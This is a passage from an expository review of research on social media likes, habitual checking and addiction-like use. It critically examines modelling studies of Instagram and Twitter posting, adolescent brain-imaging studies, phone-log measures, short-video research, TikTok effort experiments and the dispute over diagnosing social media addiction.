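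Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). They posted about once every two minutes, so the difference was roughly 13 seconds. That is a modest response to a change that more than tripled the average number of likes, but it is good evidence that likes can cause faster posting.

### Adolescents and adults

In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo, Lindström and colleagues (2024) compared age groups by fitting the same model to 1.7 million Instagram posts. The posts came from 7,718 adolescents with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 adults with estimated ages of 30 to 39. The records were from *Teens are from Mars, Adults are from Venus*, in which Han, Lee and colleagues (2016) identified teenagers and adults from their profiles and tags.

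The adolescents' average learning rate was 44 per cent higher than the adults', but people within each age group varied so much that the standardised difference was tiny (d = 0.08). If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher one than a randomly chosen adult about 52 per cent of the time. The cost of effort did not differ reliably between the groups, which counts against the idea that teenagers are simply quicker at making posts.

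Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out that adolescents' high learning rate should make them post sooner when likes are plentiful but also lose interest sooner when likes become scarce. This faster loss of interest fits poorly with the slot-machine comparison, in which users carry on through long stretches without reward.

The adolescents also averaged more likes per Instagram post than the adults (207 versus 97) and posted less often. The researchers suggest that a teenager's followers may better represent the people the teenager knows offline, which would make those followers' likes matter more. Teenagers also delete more photos than adults, partly based on how many likes the photos got, so some of their least popular posts may be missing from the data.

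Estimates for individual users are rough. Before the main analysis, the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and checked whether the fitting procedure could recover them. The correlation between the true and recovered rates was only 0.18, so the estimates captured about 3 per cent of the variation between simulated users. The procedure did recover the average difference between two simulated groups, so the comparison of age groups is more reliable than a claim about any particular teenager would be.

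In an experiment on mood, the same team recruited 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 through Instagram. Participants scrolled through memes for 14 minutes and could post one at any time by choosing from a set of six. Each meme came with the number of likes it had received from 40 earlier raters. Every available meme had 28 to 34 likes for the first seven minutes and 6 to 18 likes for the last seven.

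The adolescents' mood fell by 6.0 points on a scale from 1 to 100 after likes dropped, and the adults' fell by 2.7 (r = 0.17, a small effect). By the end, the adolescents were about five points below where they had started, while the adults were about one point above. The researchers had also expected adolescents to slow their posting more than adults, but this did not happen, so the experiment gives no sign that likes influence adolescents' posting more than adults'.

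The order of the conditions weakens even the result on mood. Everyone had the period with more likes first, and no comparison group received steady likes throughout, so part of the difference could come from adolescents getting bored with the task sooner.

The third study looked for links with brain structure in 96 people aged 18 to 24. They shared their Instagram histories, which began at age 14 on average, and had a brain scan. The researchers trained a program to predict each person's learning rate from the volumes of 83 brain regions, then noted which regions helped more than a column of random numbers did. One was the amygdala, which is involved in emotional responses and also helped to predict social anxiety and problematic social media use.

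This part was exploratory, and its evidence is weak. The analysis of learning rates used only 76 people, fewer than the number of brain regions, and relied on individual estimates that the simulations had shown to be rough. A region unrelated to learning could also outperform random numbers by chance. Because each person was scanned only once, the study cannot show whether years of likes affect the brain or whether existing brain differences affect how people respond to likes.

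### Reward learning and habit on Twitter

People may also post at a steady pace out of routine. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) built a model with separate parts for reward and habit, and fitted it to the posting records of 2,696 users of Twitter, now X. The users had taken a wellbeing survey on a University of Pennsylvania website and volunteered their account names. Their average age was 36, though a few were minors, and all had at least 80 posts within a year. The median user averaged only about one like per post.

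The habit part of the model sets the next wait to a running average of past waits, regardless of likes. The reward part shortens the wait as a running average of likes rises. A "habit weight" between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them. Suppose someone has been posting every two days, and then their likes double, so the reward part alone would give a wait of one day. With a habit weight of 0.75, the new wait is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 days.

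The researchers compared seven models, first in an exploratory sample of 1,138 people and then, after publishing their plan of analysis, in another 1,558. Models that combined habit and reward did best in both samples. They also fitted the data better than Lindström's model.

To test whether habit alone could explain the posting records, Turner and colleagues simulated users under each model. Only the simulated users who learned from rewards tended to post sooner after a post that got more likes than their recent average. Real users did too, but the effect was small (β = −0.031). This standardised coefficient means that an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a decrease of 0.031 standard deviations in the outcome.

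This pattern could also arise if followers give more likes to someone who has been quiet for a while. A long gap would then bring extra likes, and the next gap would probably be shorter simply because the last one was unusually long. The simulations could not reveal this because the model assumes that likes don't depend on the wait, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is probably false.

People who posted more often had higher habit weights (β = −0.108 between waiting time and habit weight). Younger users had slightly lower weights (β = 0.062 between age and habit weight), which agrees with the Instagram finding that adolescents respond more to likes. Women had lower weights than men, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. No measure of habit or reward learning was related to wellbeing.

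In this model, "habit" means posting at a similar pace when likes change. A high habit weight doesn't show that a cue triggered the posts or that the person acted without thinking. Someone who deliberately posts every Monday would also look habitual, so the weight is weaker evidence of automatic behaviour than a laboratory test of whether people keep responding after the reward is made worthless.

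### Likes and depression

In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that depression went with stronger responses to reward on Twitter, whereas in the laboratory it usually goes with weaker ones. Using 17 million posts by 7,736 people, they measured how the average number of likes per post on one day related to the number of posts the next day.

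The first dataset compared 1,045 users who had mentioned a depression diagnosis in a tweet with 5,001 random users. The second covered 601 adults who rated how often they had felt depressed in the past four weeks, and the third covered 1,089 adults who completed a standard depression questionnaire. In all three, more likes went with relatively more posting the next day among people with depression or stronger symptoms. The additional effects were small (β = 0.013, 0.026 and 0.008).

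Three datasets with different measures make a fluke less likely, but the results were not uniform. In the second dataset, the effect was significant when the researchers split people into high and low depression, but not when they used the full range of answers. In the third, people on average posted slightly less after a day with more likes (β = −0.017). For someone whose depression score was one standard deviation above the mean, the estimate would be about −0.009, so "more reinforced by likes" in that sample means a smaller drop in posting after likes. Mirea and colleagues suggest that this may be because its members received few likes in general.

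The researchers measured mental health only once, so the study cannot show whether depression makes people care more about likes, perhaps because they get less approval elsewhere, or whether a strong dependence on likes worsens depression. They also measured persistence, or how closely one day's number of posts followed the previous day's. Persistence was higher in people with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts, but the link disappeared under stricter controls.

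### Average likes and unpredictable likes

Lindström and colleagues wrote that their findings "give credence to the popular portrayal" of social media as a Skinner box. That is fair if the phrase means that rewards influence behaviour. The comparison with slot machines is a narrower claim, that unpredictable rewards are especially powerful, and the model contains no such effect. If one girl gets exactly 40 likes on every post and another gets either none or 80, with equal chances, their average is the same, so their optimal wait between posts in the model is also the same. The model also predicts faster responses to richer rewards on both ratio and interval schedules, so a good fit doesn't show which kind of schedule likes follow.

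The experiment with 176 people has the same limitation, because it changed the average number of likes but not their unpredictability. Each half of the session had ten equally likely like counts, with the same spread in both halves. A test of the slot-machine claim would keep the average the same and change the unpredictability, for example by giving one group 10 likes on every post and another group either 0 or 20 at random. None of these studies made that comparison, and neither do trials that hide like counts, since they remove the number altogether.

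Posting is also a small part of what people do on social media. Most users post rarely, and these studies left out those with the fewest posts. Posting takes effort, exposes the author to judgement and may happen days apart, unlike swiping, which takes almost no effort and may be repeated within seconds. The posting records also did not include people's intentions, so they cannot show whether anyone posted more than they wanted to.

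Turner and colleagues suggest that future studies could apply their model to scrolling. Researchers would then need a substitute for the like count, because a record of which videos someone watched doesn't show how rewarding each one was. Viewing time is the obvious candidate, but people sometimes watch a video to the end without enjoying it.

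## Habitual checking among adolescents in North Carolina and later studies

Like scrolling, checking an app leaves no public record, so researchers have usually asked young people how often they do it. *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* (Maza, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combined such answers with 391 brain scans, taken yearly over three years, of 169 students from three public middle schools in rural North Carolina. The students were about 13 on average at the start.

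### Counting checks in middle school

In the first year only, the students reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. For each platform, they chose one of eight answers, from less than once a day to more than 20 times. The researchers turned each answer into a number and added the three numbers together. A student who chose 6 to 10 times for Instagram, 11 to 15 for Snapchat and less than once for Facebook would score 8 + 13 + 0 = 21. To compare groups, the researchers called scores above 15 habitual (56 students), scores from 1 to 15 moderate (34) and a score of 0 nonhabitual (79).

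"Habitual" therefore means frequent here. The score doesn't show whether a cue prompted a check or whether the student had a reason for it, so someone who opened Snapchat 16 times a day to arrange lifts home would count as a habitual checker. Students in the nonhabitual group, nearly half the sample, opened none of the three apps even once a day. Some may have had no phone or stricter parents, and either could itself affect development. TikTok and YouTube weren't on the list, so a student who spent every evening on them could still score zero.

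### Waiting for a smile or a scowl

In the scanner, the students played a reaction game called the Social Incentive Delay task. Each trial began with a cue showing whether it was a reward, punishment or neutral trial. About two seconds later, a target appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. On reward trials, a fast press brought a photograph of a smiling teenager and a slow press brought a blurred face. On punishment trials, a fast press brought the blurred face and a slow one an angry face. On neutral trials, the face was blurred either way. The researchers focused on the brain's response to the cue, before any face appeared, because they suppose that people check social media in anticipation of feedback. The game only loosely resembles getting likes, which adolescents seem to learn from slightly faster than adults do.

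At age 12, habitual checkers responded less to the cues than nonhabitual checkers did. The differences appeared in the amygdala and insula, which help register emotional importance, in the ventral striatum, which is involved in motivation, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports self-control. With age, the response in the cluster that included the left amygdala and the ventral striatum rose among habitual checkers (β = 0.11) and fell among nonhabitual checkers (β = −0.12).

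Maza and colleagues think the fall may be normal development. They suggest that the rise in the prefrontal cortex could mean habitual checkers need more effort to control themselves, but they allow that growing sensitivity might help teenagers get along in a digital world. The researchers probably overestimated these differences, because they calculated them in regions they had picked for showing a difference. The pattern was the same for smiles and scowls, so they pooled the two. The results are therefore evidence about expecting other people's reactions, good or bad, and not about reward in particular.

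Maza and colleagues start from the slot-machine account, writing in their introduction that likes, notifications and messages arrive on a "maximally powerful variable reinforcement schedule" that conditions people to check. They cite an earlier article for this claim and don't test it. They had no record of when each student's likes and messages arrived, so they couldn't see whether students with less predictable feedback checked more. They couldn't test this with the scanner game either, because it adjusted its difficulty until everyone succeeded about half the time, which gave all the students nearly the same uncertainty.

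### Which comes first

The groups already differed at the start, so the study can't show what caused the difference. Earlier checking might have changed the students' brains, or students whose brains already differed might have been drawn to checking.

In *Developmental changes in brain function linked with addiction-like social media use*, Flannery, Burnell and colleagues (2024) examined whether brain development was linked with later social media use. Their 103 participants appear to come from the same cohort, since the scanner game and the average ages at each scan match. About two years after the last scan, when they were around 17, the participants answered seven questions modelled on the DSM-5's criteria for substance use disorders, including whether they ever had a craving to use social media. An answer of "sometimes" was enough to count as a symptom, and 52 of the 103 had six or seven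 symptoms, which would be classed as severe for a drug under the DSM-5. A threshold that half of a school sample passes probably includes many ordinary users as well as teenagers whose use is a problem.

The teenagers with six or more symptoms had responded strongly to smiling faces before puberty, and their response weakened as puberty went on. Among the others, the response started lower and grew. Flannery and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern. They thought some children are unusually sensitive to approval, use social media more because of it, and then become desensitised, much as drug users develop tolerance. But they had no data on how much the participants used social media during those years, so they couldn't test whether it had desensitised them.

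The result also depends on splitting the participants into two groups. When the researchers used the full count of symptoms, the largest cluster covered 130 voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan), short of the 213 needed for significance. They suggest that the split may have reduced measurement error. But splitting a scale usually loses information, and Flannery and colleagues warn against reading too much into the two groups' paths.

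The two studies seem to contradict each other. Frequent checkers started with a weak response that grew, while teenagers with many symptoms of addiction-like use started with a strong response that faded. Part of the explanation may be that Maza and colleagues measured the response to waiting for a face, while Flannery and colleagues measured the response to seeing a smile. Flannery and colleagues also examined the wait for a smile but found no significant effects. In addition, frequent checking and addiction-like use overlap only partly. Their correlation in the later study was 0.42, so differences in checking account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in symptoms.

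The later study leaves open whether brain development or addiction-like use comes first. The scans came before the questionnaire, but nobody measured addiction-like use when the participants were 12, and some may already have had symptoms. Sensitivity to approval could lead to heavy use, heavy use could change that sensitivity, or both could happen in turn. To find out, researchers would have to start before children get phones and measure both every year.

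A small preprint, *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response*, is closer to the theory because it estimates reward prediction errors. Twenty-nine adolescents aged 13 to 15 played a gambling game in a scanner. The researchers used a computer model to estimate the prediction error on each trial and measured how strongly the striatum responded to it. Participants who used social media more gambled more, and their striatum responded less to these errors. TikTok use accounted for most of the weaker response.

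Twenty-nine people are too few to establish this. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value from 0.04 to 0.67. Examining apps separately also makes a chance finding more likely. Even if the link is real, its causal direction is unclear, since teenagers who respond weakly to reward may look for more stimulation. The rewards also came from a gambling game, so the study doesn't show how the brain responds to a feed.

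### Addictive use and screen time

How often someone checks doesn't show how hard they would find it to stop. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, which followed 4,285 American children with an average age of 10 at the start. They defined addictive use as "compulsive use, difficulty disengaging, and distress when not using" (quoted in NEJM Journal Watch). The children rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more" (quoted in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*). These answers are better evidence of compulsive use than a count of checks, whether or not "addiction" is the right word.

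The children answered in the second, third and fourth years of the study, and a statistical model grouped them by how their scores changed over time. For social media, 10 per cent had high scores and another 31 per cent had rising ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025). For mobile phones, nearly half had high scores throughout. The groups come from the model, not a diagnosis, so the percentages don't mean that half of American children are addicted to their phones.

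NewYork-Presbyterian's *JAMA Study Links Addictive Screen Use to Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents* reports that about 5 per cent of the children showed suicidal behaviour, ranging from preparations to attempts, at the fourth-year assessment. Compared with children whose social media scores stayed low, those with rising scores had 2.14 times the risk and those with high scores had 2.39 times the risk. Leaving aside the researchers' adjustments for other differences between the children, the rates were roughly 3 per cent in the low group and 7 or 8 per cent in the other two.

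Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour or poor mental health. Columbia University Irving Medical Center concludes that prevention should not focus on total time. The comparison is uneven, however, because the screen time figure dates from around age 10, whereas the researchers were still asking about addictive use in the year they assessed suicidal behaviour. A recent measure often predicts better than one that is four years old. Distress may also raise the addictive-use score, because unhappy children may turn to a screen for relief. One of the statements about video games was "I play video games so I can forget about my problems."

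The link wasn't limited to social media. High scores for video games were associated with the largest difference in symptoms such as anxiety. The questions covered a child's relationship with a whole category of screen use, so they can't show which part of an app makes it hard to put down.

### What phone logs record

Eva Telzer, the senior researcher on both North Carolina scanning studies, later used phone records instead of participants' memories. In *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, Telzer and Burnell (2026) studied 51 high-school students aged 15 to 18 in 2021 and early 2022. For two weeks, the students sent daily iPhone screenshots showing their phone pickups for each hour. They averaged 64 pickups during the seven-hour school day, or one every six and a half minutes. Individual averages ranged from 13 to 144. The students spent about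 23 minutes of each school hour on their phones, so an average pickup led to about two and a half minutes of use.

The North Carolina middle-school students had reported only about 12 checks a day, but they were younger and their figure covered three apps. A pickup may have nothing to do with social media, since people also pick up a phone to see the time or answer a parent. Telzer and Burnell also collected the older students' notification counts but did not analyze them, so it is unclear how many pickups followed a notification. They had data on app categories only for a separate group of 28 students aged 11 to 14. Those students averaged 40 minutes of social media during school hours, and all but one used some.

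The hourly counts give a rough test of the idea that checking follows an interval schedule, which should produce a steady pace. The averages are fairly steady, rising from about 8 pickups in the first hour of school to 10 in the last, though students could still have checked in bursts. If every student checked at random moments at the same constant rate of nine times an hour, the standard deviation of the hourly counts would be three, but it was between seven and eight. Some of the extra spread comes from differences between students, and some may come from differences in whether teachers allow phones. A proper test would need the exact time of every pickup.

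Students who picked up their phones more often did worse on a test of self-control, in which they had to press a button for one kind of planet and hold back for another. Total screen time was not linked to performance on the test. This fits the idea that frequent checking and long use are different behaviours, but the analysis included only about 30 students and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). Weak self-control could just as plausibly cause frequent pickups.

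Larger samples show how far young people's estimates of their phone use can differ from phone records. Alexander, Linkersdörfer and colleagues (2024), in *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, put a tracking app on the phones of 1,415 adolescents, aged 14 on average, from the same national cohort that Xiao and colleagues studied. On iPhones the app could only count keystrokes, so the usage times come from Android phones. The average was five hours a day, two more than the participants had reported. Correlations between self-reports and the phone measures ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, so self-reports accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in those measures.

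For social media alone, the recorded and reported averages are closer. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours a day for 495 adolescents. They reported 1.44 hours when asked about the past year and 1.63 when asked after the tracking period. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so the close averages don't show that individual answers were accurate.

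In the same study, social media addiction scores rose with time spent, but the link was more than twice as strong for self-reported time (β = 0.15) as for logged time (β = 0.06). Teenagers who worry about their use may overestimate their hours, or think they must be addicted because they believe their hours are high. Either way, studies of compulsive use that measure both addiction and time by questionnaire will tend to exaggerate the link.

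These comparisons concern hours of use, and records of how often minors open a particular app are harder to find. In *Social Media and the Quality of Family Relationships*, for example, researchers asked children aged 10, 12 and 14 how many times a day they checked social media. From age 16, they took hours of use from the participants' iPhones instead, so the two measures can't be compared. None of these studies compared a child's own count of checks with a log, so the accuracy of the North Carolina answers is unknown.

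### Features in the research on short videos

A study can link compulsive checking to design only if it measures both. In *Taming the endless scroll?* (2026), a review led from the University of Bayreuth in Germany, Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues looked for effects of short-video design on people aged 25 or under. They name three features: personalised selection by an algorithm, infinite scroll, and rapidity (fast changes from one video to the next). Unpredictable reward isn't one of them. DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026) lists "the unpredictability of the infinite scroll" among the review's features, but Ebster and colleagues describe infinite scroll as the removal of natural stopping points.

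The review covers 42 studies with nearly 30,000 participants, according to its main text (the abstract gives 46,912). Most were surveys at a single point in time, about three-quarters came from China, and none used phone logs. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. Ebster told DW there was still too little evidence to claim that short-video platforms cause "extreme dopamine effects".

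The studies used 15 different questionnaires for problematic use, and some researchers hardly distinguished it from heavy use. One study of 1,896 students counted one to two hours of short videos a day as mild addiction and three hours or more as severe, regardless of what the viewer intended.

Another study in the review measured the amount of TikTok use separately from self-control failure, meaning use that conflicts with the person's own goals. Among 249 middle-school students, putting off going to bed correlated more strongly with self-control failure (0.53) than with the amount of use (0.28). That supports measuring intentions as well as hours. However, staying up late on TikTok is a common example of self-control failure, so the questionnaires on bedtime delay and self-control failure partly measure the same thing.

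Ebster and colleagues don't count the studies that measured a feature, but their descriptions suggest that about five of the 42 asked about the algorithm or the quality of the app's system. In one, of 822 Chinese students, those who relied more on the personalised feed had poorer working memory. In a poll of 96 people, more compulsive scrolling was associated with boredom and with believing that the app's recommendations were accurate. In a survey of 905 rural Chinese adolescents, those who saw the feed as a threat to their autonomy were more inclined to resist its recommendations. These answers describe what users think of a feature, so two people with identical feeds could answer differently. As the review describes them, none of the 42 studies compared an endless feed with one that stops, or measured how unpredictable the videos were.

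## An experimental test of TikTok use as addiction

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) measured how hard people would work for time on TikTok. Most studies of compulsive use rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. The two experiments involved 330 adults aged 18 to 35. The researchers published their analysis plans in advance and looked for three patterns associated with drug addiction: raised wanting, more wanting than liking, and continued effort for a reward that has become worse.

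### Wanting, liking and spoiled rewards

The idea that wanting can outgrow liking comes from incentive sensitisation theory, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. It explains why people may crave a drug they no longer much enjoy. According to the theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, which increases wanting. Liking relies mainly on other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids, and stays level or declines as the person builds tolerance. If TikTok affects its users in the same way, they should want it more than comparable entertainment, and more than their enjoyment of it would explain.

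Researchers tell habits from goal-directed actions by deliberately spoiling a reward, a method called devaluation. In many experiments, addicted animals and people have kept working for the spoiled reward. But Gunschera and colleagues cite work by Hogarth in which drug users seeking treatment adjusted their choices normally. A TikTok user who responds to devaluation might therefore still be addicted.

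### Clicking for time on an app

Participants first clicked a mouse as fast as they could, which set a personal maximum. They then received a series of offers, each combining one of four levels of effort with a reward of two to five points. The easiest level required clicking at 30 per cent of the maximum speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90 per cent for 17 seconds. Anyone who declined an offer waited for the same length of time and got one point. The researchers told participants that those with more points would spend more of a later waiting period on the app rather than reading magazines, but everyone got the same time on the app.

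The researchers used a model to separate a person's general willingness to work from their reactions to particular offers. The chance of accepting an offer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + S))), where S = b·R − c·E²

R is the reward in points, E is the effort, and the weights b and c set how much each matters to the person. α is the person's readiness to accept regardless of the offer, which Gunschera and colleagues used as their measure of wanting. When the points and the effort cancel out (S = 0), someone with an α of 0 accepts half the time, and someone with an α of 1 accepts 73 per cent of the time.

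In Experiment 1, 95 people in Cambridge, aged 22 on average, did the task twice about a week apart, once for TikTok and once for Netflix. Netflix was the comparison because it also offers on-screen entertainment, but without an endless stream of short videos. After each task, participants used the app for ten minutes and rated three times how pleasant it was.

Experiment 2 took place online and compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Everyone did the task once for normal TikTok and once for TikTok in greyscale without sound. In a pilot study with 49 people, removing both colour and sound had made the app much less pleasant (d = 1.75).

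### Equal effort, less enjoyment

Gunschera and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here is the probability of the data if there is a difference, divided by their probability if there is none. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is a difference, 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if there is none, and 1 means they are equally likely either way. By convention, values between a third and three are only "anecdotal" evidence. The last column of the table shows the probability of a difference given the data, assuming the chances were even beforehand.

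| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | Bayes factor | Chance of a difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting: TikTok and Netflix | 0.085 (−0.101 to 0.277) | 0.341 | 25% |
| Gap between wanting and liking: TikTok and Netflix | 0.373 (0.167 to 0.585) | 145 | 99% |
| Wanting: normal and greyscale TikTok | −0.005 (−0.129 to 0.119) | 0.151 | 13% |
| Wanting: "addicted" group and controls | −0.158 (−0.403 to 0.081) | 0.668 | 40% |
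| Gap between wanting and liking: "addicted" group and controls | 0.017 (−0.207 to 0.248) | 0.281 | 22% |
| Response to devaluation: "addicted" group and controls | −0.203 (−0.453 to 0.038) | 1.137 | 53% |

People were about as willing to put in effort for TikTok as for Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, as the addiction account predicts, but this came from lower liking (−0.58) rather than higher wanting (0.15, with an interval that includes zero). The lower liking is consistent with *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, a survey of 415 people in which short videos were associated with more negative self-evaluations than long ones.

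Gunschera and colleagues argue that this result excludes the changes in the dopamine system that incentive sensitisation theory describes, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Under the theory, liking can fall over time, so a person who had gradually stopped enjoying TikTok but wanted it as much as ever would also show low liking and ordinary wanting. A single comparison with Netflix can't distinguish that person from someone who never enjoyed TikTok much.

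Experiment 2 gives better evidence against the theory. The gap between wanting and liking was about the same in both groups, and it did not rise with scores on a standard addiction questionnaire in either experiment (correlations −0.06 and 0.02). The people who felt addicted enjoyed normal TikTok more than the controls did, by 0.41 standard deviations (Bayes factor 48), and their enjoyment fell further when the app went grey and silent (Bayes factor 35). If they had built up tolerance, as drug users do, they should have enjoyed normal TikTok less.

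Devaluation reduced enjoyment by 0.97 standard deviations across the sample but barely changed wanting. The researchers had predicted that the "addicted" group would respond less to devaluation than the controls. The estimate was in the opposite direction, and in a one-sided test they added afterwards, the data were about nine times as likely if the predicted difference did not exist as if it did.

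### How much the null results show

The controls, too, kept working for a version of TikTok that they enjoyed much less. Wanting may be that separate from liking, even in people without problematic use. Or α may be a poor measure of how attractive a reward is, in which case the similar results for TikTok and Netflix mean less, since all three tests of addiction relied on α. The model gives some reason to suspect this, because if time on TikTok becomes less valuable, so does each point, which should lower b, the weight on points, more than α.

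Other features of the task could have evened out people's effort. Declining an offer meant sitting idle for just as long, so some participants may have clicked to pass the time. They could also open TikTok without any effort once the session ended, which makes a few minutes of it a weak reward. Gunschera and colleagues support the method by citing studies in which dopamine-depleting drugs made animals less willing to work for rewards. But no group with a recognised addiction, such as gambling, did the task for a reward they craved, so the experiments don't show that the task would have detected an addiction.

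Some of the null results are also statistically weak. The Bayes factor of 0.668 for the difference in wanting between the two groups is hardly evidence, and the interval includes differences of up to 0.4 standard deviations. In the paper's comparisons of liking, negative numbers mean that the "addicted" group scored higher. If the same holds for wanting, the estimate slightly favours the addiction account. The researchers chose a sample large enough to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The evidence that devaluation left wanting unchanged is stronger, at between six and seven to one.

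The task also captures automatic checking poorly. Each offer required a decision about effort and points, whereas a girl who opens TikTok at every bus stop may do so without deciding to. Turner and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the TikTok experiments, suggest that intermittent rewards and infinite scroll may make people rely more on habit. A habit could bring someone back to the app 30 times a day without making them more willing to work for five minutes of it, so low wanting in this task would be compatible with a strong habit.

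Neither experiment varied how unpredictable the rewards were. TikTok and Netflix differ in many ways, including the length of the videos and who chooses them. In the Netflix session, participants had a minute to pick something and then could not switch, while on TikTok they could keep swiping. Greyscale made every video duller but left the next one just as hard to predict. Even if wanting had been higher for TikTok, that would not have shown that a variable-ratio schedule was the cause. For the same reason, the null result doesn't show that unpredictability has no effect on how long people scroll.

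No minors took part in either experiment. The average age was 22 in the first and between 27 and 28 in the second. Adolescents seem to respond slightly more to likes than adults do, and some of the North Carolina students already checked social media often at 12. Adults who have used such apps for ten years may have lost an early craving or never had one.

### Evidence of addiction-like differences

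Ihssen and Wadsley (2020), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, found the pattern that was missing from the TikTok experiments. They surveyed 358 young adults, mostly Durham University students, with an average age of 21. Of these, 240 answered separate questions about their urges to use social networks (wanting) and their enjoyment of them (liking). Wanting had a correlation of 0.63 with problematic use and 0.57 with how often people checked, while liking had almost no correlation with either.

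Some of this is probably overlap between the questions. Ihssen and Wadsley based their measure of problematic use on the DSM-5's criteria for substance addiction, which include craving, so people who report strong urges may also score highly on problematic use. This objection applies less to checking. Both studies could also be right, because an urge set off by an app's logo takes almost no effort to satisfy, and people might feel many such urges without being willing to click hard for a block of time.

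Ihssen also worked on a study in which people tried to give up social media for a week. According to TIME, 87 per cent could not stay off it entirely, but their use fell from between three and four hours a day to about half an hour. Their cravings did not rise the way the researchers would have expected from withdrawal. Half an hour a day may have been enough to keep cravings from rising, so the result is only modest evidence against addiction.

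In *Computational mechanisms underlying the impact of Pavlovian bias on instrumental learning*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 33 problematic users and 32 regular users learn by trial and error whether to respond to a signal or hold back. People tend to act when a signal indicates a possible reward. This tendency, called Pavlovian bias, helps when acting earns the reward but interferes when holding back does. Problematic users learned less well than regular users when they had to hold back to win, but not when the aim was to avoid a punishment. Outside the laboratory, a similar bias might lead a teenager to tap a promising notification after deciding to ignore it.

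The detailed results only partly support this explanation. Liu and the other researchers estimated each person's Pavlovian bias towards reward, and it was almost unrelated to the severity of their problematic use (ρ = 0.04). The clearest link was that people with more severe problems had lower reward sensitivity, meaning that rewards influenced their choices less (ρ = −0.66). That correlation is probably inflated, because it combines two groups that the researchers had selected for being different. Lower reward sensitivity also contrasts with the finding that people who felt addicted to TikTok enjoyed it more than others. Perhaps people who respond weakly to most rewards find TikTok unusually attractive, but neither study tested this.

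If problematic social media use changes the dopamine system, brain scans might show it. Shannon, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI*, scanned 72 adults aged 18 to 35 for neuromelanin, a pigment in dopamine-producing cells that gives an indirect measure of dopamine function. They found no significant link between neuromelanin signal and problematic use (p = 0.65). The sample was small, and it was unusual in that half the participants had a close relative with a psychotic disorder.

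### The dispute over the label

Neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, includes social media addiction. Both do include one non-drug addiction, gambling disorder, and the ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which the DSM-5 lists only as a condition for further study. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Engineered Addiction* that the psychiatrist Marc Potenza has suggested that doctors could diagnose problematic social media use under the existing ICD-11 category "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors".

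Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* (2026) prints extracts from a Nature commentary by Dar Meshi, who studies the psychology of technology use at Michigan State University. Meshi writes that before recognising social media addiction as a diagnosis, the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, would need evidence that the behaviour causes real harm and is linked to an underlying biological process. It would also have to conclude that the benefits of a diagnosis outweigh harms such as stigma. In 2013 the association treated social media as part of general internet addiction, which did not meet these conditions. Meshi says that most research since then, including his own, is correlational. He wants trained experts with better data from the companies to settle the question, not jurors like those who found against Meta and Google in March 2026.

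The usual questionnaires can't show whether TikTok use is an addiction, because they are partly based on the assumption that it is. According to *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, the widely used Bergen scale began as a measure of Facebook addiction and reflects six elements of addiction: salience (how far the activity dominates a person's life), tolerance, mood change, conflict, withdrawal and relapse. A high score shows that people report such experiences with social media, but not that the cause is the same as in drug addiction. Gunschera and colleagues found no link between Bergen scores and any of their three patterns. They suggest that the scale may instead measure distress, impairment or a feeling of lost control, all of which can matter to a patient whatever their cause.

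Those who favour the label can answer that doctors diagnose addictions, including gambling disorder, from symptoms and harm rather than from a clicking test. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, found that every DSM-5 criterion for internet gaming disorder except deceiving others about one's use was more than 80 per cent accurate in identifying social media addiction. They also found that people with problematic social media use were as severely affected as people with gaming disorder. If gaming disorder is an addiction, it is hard to see why an equally disabling pattern of social media use should not be. The criteria's accuracy can't establish this alone, though, because it shows only that they identify people whom the researchers already counted as cases.

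In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón describes very serious cases, including children and adolescents who are failing at school and in conflict with their families. She says that without official criteria, clinicians have to rely on various questionnaires. Meshi agrees that a formal diagnosis would improve screening and help researchers develop treatments.

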